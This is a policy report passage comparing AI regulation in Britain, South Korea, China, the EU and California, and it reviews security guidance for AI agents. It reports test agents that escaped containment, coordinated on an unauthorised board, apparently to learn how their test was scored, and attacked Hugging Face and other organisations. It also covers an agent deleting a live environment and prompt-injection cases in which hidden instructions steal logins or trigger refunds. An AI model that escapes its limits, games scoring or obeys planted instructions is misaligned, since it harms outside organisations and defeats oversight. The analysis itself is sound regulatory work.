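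Much of the bill resembles the state laws. All three use the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, and the bill's rule on fees is similar to the one in Illinois. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill reflected proposals the company had made earlier in the year. The important addition is that an official could ask a judge to stop a dangerous release. S.B. 53 lets California fine a company for breaking its own promises, but neither it nor its two successors lets an official do this. Supporters of the state laws might reasonably accept preemption in exchange for this power. But they would be giving up working laws for a bill that still needs Trump's signature, and on 14 September he said existing powers were enough.

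## Why did Britain, South Korea and China take different routes?

Britain, South Korea and China all signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which left each country free to write its own rules. In 2024 Britain promised a law on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced one by the end of November 2026. South Korea passed a general AI law that includes safety duties for very large systems. China began controlling the output of public AI services a few months before it signed the declaration, and has since published voluntary guidance on catastrophic risks and loss of control.

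### Britain's missing bill

British ministers had decided to leave AI to existing regulators before ChatGPT was released. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a House of Lords committee judged existing regulation sufficient in 2018 and thought the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. After Britain left the EU, ministers also saw light regulation as a way to attract business. A government paper of July 2022 stated that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself".

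The white paper of March 2023 kept to this approach. It gave regulators five principles to apply in their own fields (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge decisions) but no new powers. If a bank used AI to refuse loans, the financial and data protection regulators would handle complaints under the laws they already enforced. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that at least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI and that none is dedicated to it.

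None of these regulators was clearly responsible for a developer whose model could help someone make a pathogen. The Conservative government accepted in February 2024 that such developers would eventually need binding rules, but wanted to understand the risks better first. Labour won the election that July and used the King's Speech to promise legislation placing requirements on developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*, an opinion piece from March 2026, mentions talk of a draft bill by the end of 2024 and criticises the lack of a bill or consultation 20 months after the promise.

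Ministers have given several reasons for waiting. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters in August 2026 that he cared more about safe outcomes than about any particular mechanism, and that binding rules could follow if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* also reports his claim that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. If he values that access, he has good reason not to antagonise the companies that grant it.

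At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan gave a much weaker reason. He said that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer Breese interviewed, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Developers who copy protected works without permission risk a lawsuit from the owners, but no law forbids them to train a model.

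British copyright law also does little to restrict models trained abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Most of the models that worry ministers come from American companies, and a rule that discourages training in Britain does not restrict those models.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both houses of Parliament, called for an AI bill on 14 September 2026. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) points out that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block dangerous ones, and that the AI Security Institute has no statutory powers. Its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), objects that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses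 that use their systems, although those businesses are often badly placed to find or fix faults. The committee wants a single AI regulator, bans on some uses, and prior approval for other high-risk systems.

The committee's proposal is much broader than the law Labour promised. The committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, so its bill would resemble the whole of the EU's AI Act. The promised law would have covered only a few developers. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness expected it to be very narrow, because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The government could therefore pass a frontier law without addressing most of the committee's complaints.

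So far it has done neither. The deadline for answering the committee passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but he did so as an individual MP. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the authorities. Such bills rarely become law without government support, and this one was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

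The British government is instead using a cybersecurity bill. In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with loss of control and the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the plans contained "no obligation on AI developers". She feared that only the victims of an incident, such as hospitals and power companies, would have to report it.

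Narayan argued that expert institutions matter as much as laws, comparing the government's approach with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which was set up with four inspectors because earlier laws had not been enforced. But an Act of Parliament gave those inspectors the power to enter mills, and the AI Security Institute has no power to enter laboratories. Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments on statutory powers for the institute. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes these amendments and a separate proposal for a single cyber regulator, which the government was resisting.

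On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human control. He called for international agreement on human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and keeping AI away from bad actors. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to pass the cybersecurity bill, but did not mention a bill on frontier models. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that he hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. Three years after Britain hosted the Bletchley summit on AI safety, Burnham described his statement as "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*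 (Byrne, 2026).

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1. Since 22 January 2026 the Act has required companies to tell people when they are using generative AI. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, must manage its risks and provide human oversight. The Act also funds research, data centres and training, because lawmakers wanted to build the AI industry as well as regulate it.

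Article 32 requires developers of very large systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The Act leaves the compute threshold to an enforcement decree, a set of detailed rules that the government can change without a new vote in the assembly.

The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, the same as California's and ten times the EU's. To be covered, a system above that threshold must also meet the science ministry's criteria on how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights. The criteria can therefore exempt a large but harmless model, but they can't extend coverage to a dangerous one below the threshold.

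Korean developers are nowhere near the threshold. SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the country's largest models, uses about 33 billion parameters for each token, and the company trained it on roughly 10 trillion tokens. The standard approximation gives

6 × (3.3 × 10^10) × 10^13 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

which is about one-fiftieth of the threshold. In practice, then, the safety duties would fall first on American companies. The Act applies to foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users, and the largest must appoint a representative in South Korea.

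The penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about $20,000). If a developer neglects its safety duties, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year, so companies should face no fines before late January 2027.

Korean start-ups wanted more time and clearer rules. Startup Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 101 AI start-ups before the Act took effect and found that only 2 per cent had a proper plan for complying. Companies must decide for themselves whether their AI is high-impact, and many feared getting it wrong. They also complained that the ministry could easily investigate a small company in Seoul but would struggle to investigate a small foreign rival with no Korean office. These complaints mostly concern labels and high-impact uses, since no start-up is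 likely to train a model with 10^26 FLOP.

Civil society groups thought the Act too weak. Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, and its allies objected that the law bans no uses of AI and mainly protects "users". A hospital or bank that buys an AI system counts as a user, while the patient or loan applicant has far fewer rights. South Korea's human rights commission also criticised the decree for defining high-impact AI too vaguely. The grace period addresses the start-ups' complaint about time but leaves people harmed in the first year with even less protection.

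### China's rules and frameworks

China's binding rules cover AI services and the content they produce. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other departments issued interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. An earlier draft would have required developers to guarantee that training data and output were accurate, which no developer of a language model could do. The final version relaxed this requirement and exempted research and internal use.

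A company with a chatbot that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. A technical standard of February 2024 explains what the assessment involves:

- The company checks at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.
- It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must pass.
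- The chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of harmless questions.

Because of the last test, a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. The regulator reviews the file before the service goes public, so the filing works like a licence. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted 302 services.

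The 31 risks on China's list include subversion, terrorism, pornography, discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets. The list omits biological weapons and loss of control. A chatbot that criticised the Communist Party would fail the tests, but they would not show whether a model could deceive the people who monitor it. A laboratory that trained such a model for its own use would not have to file. California, by contrast, requires large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

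Chinese officials do discuss these dangers in other documents. In September 2024 a national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks. It also warns, much more bluntly than the Bletchley Declaration, that a future system might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

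Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, added a principle on preventing loss of control. It discusses the risks of openly released models, proposes grading AI systems by their abilities, use and scale, and recommends ways for people to shut a system down in an emergency. Both versions are guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them. The safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed in December 2024 also carry no penalties.

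Foreign readers disagree about how seriously to take such documents. Reasons for scepticism are that China published the framework in English as well as Chinese and benefits from looking responsible abroad. But Chinese guidance sometimes becomes law. The same standards committee issued voluntary advice on labelling AI-generated content in August 2023, and labels became compulsory two years later. Extending the filing tests to cover weapons or loss of control would be much better evidence of China's intentions than a third version of the framework.

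China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, planned in both 2023 and 2024 to submit a draft to the legislature, but its 2025 plan mentioned only legislative work on the "healthy development" of AI. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added one article on AI. The article supports research and calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision, but sets no threshold or test for frontier models.

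### Three explanations

| | Britain | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Existing regulators apply existing law | One general AI law | Departmental rules on services and content |
| State check before release | Voluntary testing | None | Compulsory assessment and filing for many public services |
| Binding duties aimed at severe risks from frontier models | None | Risk management above 10^26 FLOP, if other criteria are met | None |
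| Position on loss of control | Voluntary testing; amendments to a cyber bill planned | General safety duties | Non-binding framework |

Legal tradition explains the form of these measures fairly well. British governments often give regulators broad principles and let them work out the details. South Korea has many "basic acts" that set a direction and leave the numbers to a decree. In China, departments can issue interim rules without waiting for the legislature, and they had regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes before chatbots.

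But tradition did not prevent Britain from passing a strict law. The Online Safety Act became law six days before the Bletchley summit opened, and lets one regulator, Ofcom, fine internet companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue. Ministers could have given a law on frontier AI the same structure. Tradition also does not explain why China made its content rules binding but issued only guidance on loss of control over AI, since the same departments could have made both binding. The more likely reason is that the Communist Party has treated uncontrolled speech as a threat for decades, while loss of control is a newer and less certain danger.

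Governments have a reason to regulate frontier developers lightly when those developers are based in their country. This fits South Korea, whose threshold does not cover its own companies, and may help to explain why China exempted research. It fits Britain badly. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and Britain has no domestically owned developer comparable to OpenAI or DeepSeek, so on this theory a British law should have been easy to pass.

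Ritchie and colleagues suggest why having few developers might instead make a country cautious about legislating. They argue that Britain lacks America's direct influence over the industry, the EU's market power and China's economic weight, so a company that disliked a British law could perhaps release its model elsewhere first. But South Korea legislated even though its economy is only about half the size of Britain's. China has strong developers of its own and still made them file their products before launch.

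Competition with the United States, or fear of offending it, is the best explanation for Britain's recent delay. Davé (2026), in *AI Report Card Update!*, suspects a "Washington effect", in which American hostility to new laws discourages other governments from passing them. Britain also depends on American goodwill to test new models, which is its main source of information. In 2026 the Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing some of these models, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, and the British institute had only recently resumed testing by October. After that, ministers would think carefully before imposing duties on the companies that make the models.

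Britain chose its light approach well before Trump returned to office, and it didn't follow Biden's example when he made developers report their largest training runs in October 2023. South Korea relies on the United States for its defence but still let its Act take effect on schedule, although American pressure may partly explain the small fines and the grace period. Competition doesn't always lead to deregulation. China wrote its 2023 rules when American chip controls were already tightening and its developers were well behind OpenAI. Competition probably had more influence on Chinese leaders' decision to postpone a comprehensive law, which could have restricted research as well as services offered to the public.

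Domestic politics also mattered. The South Korean assembly passed its Act almost unanimously less than two weeks after impeaching the president, which suggests the parties had already settled most of their differences on AI. Britain has had three prime ministers since Bletchley, and the science and technology department that would have written the promised bill no longer exists.

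## Do rules written for AI models cover what AI agents do?

The rules governments had written by 2026 mostly apply when a company puts a model on the market or when a model contributes to very serious harm. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems while developers were still testing the agents. No one is known to have been injured. European lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that is still being tested. California's S.B. 53 does cover testing, but its definition of a reportable incident leaves out most of what the agents did.

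### What the agents did

OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which investigated the attack independently, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought these agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

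The Portuguese newspaper DN reported in *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* that the agents took data and passwords. Euronews reported that the attack also affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic Over Agents* (2026).

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. At the end of the month, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. For OpenAI, this must mean before it admitted its role, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

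Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three versions of its Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests. It found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 tests, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*. Anthropic dated the earliest case to April and said malicious software from its Mythos 5 model had run on 15 systems. It blamed the incidents on a misunderstanding with Irregular, its testing partner, that had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic said Claude had neither escaped from the tests nor deliberately tried to.

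An OpenAI agent also got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny, which tracks such incidents, lists the breach alongside the attack on Hugging Face. How serious such a breach is depends on what the agent could reach, since patients' records are far more sensitive than health statistics.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, also mentioned loss-of-control incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to the Italian site Punto Informatico.

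### Does the AI Act apply to a model under test?

The AI Act places duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The agents were still being tested, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service.

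The exemption does not cover testing "in real-world conditions", which the Act uses to mean planned trials of a system's intended purpose outside a laboratory. Although Hugging Face is a real company, OpenAI had planned to keep its agents inside the test, so the exception helps the Commission less than it might seem to.

The Commission argues that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," an unnamed official told Euronews, but said the attack on Hugging Face had crossed that line. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman on digital matters, went slightly further, saying the Commission could apply the Act to any provider from the test phase onwards if a loss of control affected the European market, according to *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, an AFP report published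 by Boursorama.

The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for making someone responsible, because outsiders suffer the same damage whether or not the developer has started selling the model. But it doesn't show that this law makes the developer responsible, since a government could have strict rules for selling vaccines and none for laboratories.

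Other parts of the EU's rules give the Commission better support. A developer must notify the Commission when a planned training run will pass the compute threshold, which can happen months before release. The code of practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic signed, also asks for safety tests during training. Lawmakers therefore intended some oversight of models before they went on sale. Scannell could reply that these specific duties don't cancel a general exemption for testing.

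The dispute may also depend on which model was involved. The exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market, so it would protect a company much less if it was already selling the model in Europe. Anthropic had made Mythos 5 available to a limited number of partners by the time it disclosed the breaches. A court would have to decide whether this limited access counts as placing the model on the EU market, and whether it began before the breach in question.

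Four members of the European Parliament agree with the lawyers about what the law says but want to change it. They complained that the Act does not cover research, development or testing, which they said leaves Europeans at the mercy of "dangerous experiments". One of them, Brando Benifei, helped to write the Act. Boursorama also reports his view that the Act had anticipated incidents in which agents escape control. Both statements can be true, because lawmakers could foresee the danger and still exempt the laboratory where it first appeared. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to address risks including loss of control, but only for models within its scope.

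If the four members are right, the EU needs to amend the Act, which could take years. Relying on the Commission's reading would be much faster, but a court could reject it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents these cases as the first test of the Act's limits.

Even if a court accepted the Commission's reading, the timing of the attack on Hugging Face would be a problem. The attack took place three weeks before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, called this "an uncomfortable coincidence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). OpenAI could argue that the Commission can't punish it for anything it did before that date, and the Commission could answer that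 the duties themselves had already applied for almost a year.

### The Commission's questions

The Commission began by requesting information, which let it collect evidence before a court had settled the scope of the law. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which must be a few days late. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as a company that breaks the Act's main duties for models.

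On 9 October the European Commission held a special meeting of its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to discuss the loss-of-control incidents and whether people can still monitor the newest models. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen told the panel that providers of the most advanced models had received the first requests, which covered, among other things, whether their models ran in environments the models could not escape. The experts warned that many incidents might be going unreported.

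Five days later, Virkkunen gave a speech in Dublin about the requests, and Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received them. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen was probably describing the August requests, since they cover the same subjects she listed (security, outside evaluation and monitoring), though several reports treated this as a new investigation.

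The AI Office's questions of 6 November were new. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Virkkunen explained the reason to Portuguese journalists a few days later. The companies had reported incidents, she said, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This may be a harder problem than the dispute over testing, because a company can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed, even if a court rules that the reporting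 duty applies. OpenAI took a week to connect its agents to an attack that Hugging Face had already made public.

Virkkunen also told the journalists that the Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. That expectation comes from the voluntary code, not the Act, so her description will strengthen Meta's complaint that the code goes beyond the law.

Virkkunen said formal investigations were a possible next step. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to go further if necessary, from running its own model evaluations to removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to check developers' claims independently, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

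The AI Office may find that difficult. Benifei doubts that it has enough technical staff and political support. The EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiation before it could test Anthropic's Mythos model, which the US government had largely kept within the United States. An unnamed European official told AFP this could happen again and acknowledged that Europe's dependence on American technology makes it harder to confront American companies.

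### The Hugging Face attack under S.B. 53

California's law avoids the European argument about testing because it covers risks from developing a model and using it inside the company, as well as from releasing it. But developers have to report only "critical safety incidents", and three of the four kinds the law defines require serious harm. OpenAI's best models probably exceed the law's compute threshold, though outsiders can't be sure.

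| Kind of incident | What the law requires | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury | Not met, because there was no known injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of model behaviour | The behaviour fits, but the known harm is far too small |
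| Loss of control | A frontier model escapes control and causes death or bodily injury | Control failed, but there was no known injury |
| Deception of the developer | A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Uncertain |

The agents' behaviour meets the control conditions fairly easily. They carried out a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful human oversight, and acted outside the limits of their test. The attack therefore does not qualify as the second or third kind of incident only because it did too little damage. If it had disabled a hospital that relied on Hugging Face and a patient had died, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control.

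Deception is the only kind of incident on the list that requires no injury or damage. To show it, California's attorney general would first need evidence that the agents had deceived OpenAI. An unauthorised message board suggests evasion but doesn't prove deception, because an agent can break an unenforced rule without misleading anyone. To deceive OpenAI, the agents would have had to hide the board, disguise their messages or give false accounts of their work.

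The exception for tests probably would not help OpenAI, because it covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack. It would be a weak argument here that any hacking test invites a model to get round controls, because these controls were meant to keep the agents inside the test.

The last condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the hardest to judge. About 700 agents cooperated in an attack on an outside company, which is some evidence that future agents could do far worse. But METR's finding about the scoring system suggests that these agents had a narrow aim, and the known damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The law does not specify how much the risk must rise or how to measure it.

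If the attack qualified, OpenAI had to report it to the state within 15 days of discovering what had happened. Counted from 20 July, the deadline was 4 August. OpenAI's public statements would not have met this requirement, and outsiders can't check whether it filed a report because these reports are not public.

The Anthropic breaches fit the definition even less well. According to Anthropic, its models had internet access by mistake and did not try to escape, so they did not deceive the company. There was also no known injury. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would make little difference to an incident that doesn't qualify.

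The EU's code of practice sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If that limit applied to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July, even though nobody was known to be hurt. California, where the company is based, might not require such a report for the same attack.

California's legislators could have spared a small state office from minor reports without requiring an injury, for example by covering only agents that enter an outsider's systems. The office's limited capacity therefore does not fully justify the law's harm conditions.

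California could also fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. If OpenAI promised in its framework to isolate agents during tests and did not, the attorney general could bring a case without proving any injury.

### Five areas where the AI Act fits agents poorly

The 2026 incidents concern agents that escape from tests. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examine more broadly how well the AI Act governs agents that companies sell and use. They accept that the Act applies to most agents, because it defines an AI system as one that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. But they argue that its duties assume a fairly stable product, clear divisions of responsibility between companies, and a person who decides what to do with each output.

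Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only to high-risk uses, and many agents have no such use. Running a small shop, for example, isn't a high-risk use, though agents have failed at it. In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. An improved version at a newspaper's offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

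The paper finds problems in five areas for agents in high-risk uses and the models behind them. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026), an article for general readers by the paper's first two writers, summarises these problems. Most of the examples below also come from that article.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which assumes that someone can tell a correct output from an incorrect one. But an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so there may be no single correct allocation. The Act's robustness requirement fits agents better, but it mainly covers technical failures such as crashes and hardly covers gradual shifts in an agent's goals. Technical standards could fix much of this by requiring developers to test agents over long tasks and set limits on unacceptable results.

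**Misuse.** An attacker hid instructions in a web page, and an agent that visited the page for a user followed them and sent the user's login details to the attacker. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against familiar attacks such as corrupted training data. It does not name hidden instructions, but they arguably count as inputs designed to make a model commit errors, which it does mention. A larger gap is that only the developers of the most capable models have to address misuse specifically. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model has only general cybersecurity duties.

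The EU AI Act's data rules are written for a developer who collects a dataset, checks it and then releases the system, but an agent keeps collecting data as it works. For example, an assistant might read a user's medical letters to arrange an appointment, then mention the illness in an email to the user's employer. Checking the training data would not have prevented this. The EU's data protection law still applies, and it restricts the use of personal data for new purposes. Regulators could use it to deal with the worst cases without changing the AI Act.

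**Equity.** Some organisations must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. This duty does not generally cover private employers, so a company could let an agent reject job applicants without making such an assessment. The paper also objects that agents may change through use, while the Act requires an assessment only at certain points. This second objection is easier to answer because organisations must update the assessment when relevant circumstances change. The Commission's template, which was still a draft in November 2026, could specify that this includes changes in an agent's behaviour, but it can't extend the duty to private employers.

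The Act's oversight rules require that a person be able to stop a high-risk system, for example with a stop button. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. They cite Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which deleted a live computing environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage. But the Act also says oversight must suit a system's risks and level of autonomy. A regulator could reasonably read this as requiring human approval before an agent deletes data or spends money.

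As these examples suggest, regulators can adapt broad terms such as "robustness" and "oversight" to agents much more easily than they can extend a duty to companies that lawmakers left out. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the EU to build on its existing rules. They want technical standards for high-risk systems to cover agents explicitly, and they want the AI Office to issue guidance for developers of the most capable models. There is still time to write the standards, because the high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027. The guidance is more urgent because the duties it would explain already apply.

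One of their questions for the AI Office was what a model developer must do about risks that arise when agents interact, even if no single output is harmful. The code of practice recognises such risks but does not explain how to reduce them. The question came up in practice two months later at Hugging Face, where many of the 70,000 messages between OpenAI's agents may have looked harmless individually. A company that checks each agent separately could miss what the agents are doing together.

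Enforcement is also more complicated for agents than for models. According to Mondaq, the AI Office oversees models and any AI system built by the company that made its underlying model. National authorities oversee most other systems. If a bank used an agent that a small company had built on OpenAI's model, a national authority would oversee the agent and the AI Office would oversee the model. If something went wrong, each authority might need evidence held by a company that the other supervises. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", and better wording in the standards would not solve it.

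### Consumer protection and computer crime law

General laws have no compute threshold and no exemption for testing AI models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny. These demands work much like subpoenas, and the FTC can use them to obtain records that companies don't have to hand over under the White House accord or S.B. 53.

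The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A company that advertised safeguards it didn't have might have deceived its customers. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The owners of data on Hugging Face could hardly have avoided an attack by another company's agents. But the FTC would still have to show that their injuries were substantial and resulted from a business practice rather than a single accident.

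A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging a violation of California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the lawsuit completely without merit. The law prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without permission. OpenAI knowingly started a hacking test, but it did not know that its agents would leave the test and attack a real company. A court could find that OpenAI did not act knowingly, or it could hold the company responsible for what its software did on its behalf. The non-profit may also have to show that it has the right to sue, because the law gives that right only to owners and lessees of the affected computers or data who suffered a loss.

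Lawsuits can compensate victims, unlike the duties to test models and report incidents, but suing is slow, and a victim must first find out whose agent was responsible. The four members of the European Parliament and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, regret that the EU gave up its plan for special liability rules on AI. Pandit told AFP that Europe still has its cybersecurity and data protection laws. A European company attacked by an escaped agent can also sue under national law, but it may have to prove that a developer on another continent was careless in tests that only the developer has seen.

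## What do the first measures written for AI agents require?

Under the first measures written for AI agents, organisations should limit what each agent can do, give it its own identity, record its actions and decide who is responsible for them. This should make it easier for someone harmed by an agent to find out whose it was and what it did, which they need to know before a lawsuit can make much progress. Most of these measures are guidance from 2026 and carry no penalties, although the general laws behind them often do.

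### What the security agencies recommend

The most detailed advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which comes from six cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, released it on 1 May, more than two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

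The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them unrestricted access. They also write that agents increasingly operate in defence and critical infrastructure. That work is hard to call low-risk, so some organisations were apparently already using agents for riskier work than the agencies advised.

Most of the advice applies established security methods to agents, which helps because companies already employ people who understand those methods. But agents also create a new problem, because they can treat almost any text they read as an instruction, including text an attacker has hidden in an email or web page.

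The document contains more than 100 recommended practices. It stresses strict limits on access but otherwise does little to rank the practices, so a small company would struggle to know where to begin.

### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to £50 without human approval. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and tells the payment system to return the money. The shop and its figures are invented, but the controls come from the joint guidance.

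The first control is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. This agent needs to read one customer's order and refund the card that paid for it. It doesn't need to see other customers' orders, choose a different card or raise its own limit.

These limits are more secure if the shop's payment system enforces them. A customer could attach a receipt containing a hidden instruction to refund £900 to another card, which might override the £50 limit if that limit appears only in the agent's written instructions. A payment system that rejects refunds over £50 and unfamiliar cards would block the attack even if the agent followed the hidden instruction.

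A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. An attacker who obtains 400 refunds of £50 overnight takes £20,000 without exceeding the limit on any one refund. The agencies therefore also recommend limits on how fast an agent can act and automatic alerts for unusual patterns.

The shop should also check the agent's permission every time it acts. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company checks a customer support agent's access only when the agent starts up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, uses the old permissions to reach customers' accounts, and moves on to other agents that handle billing and refunds.

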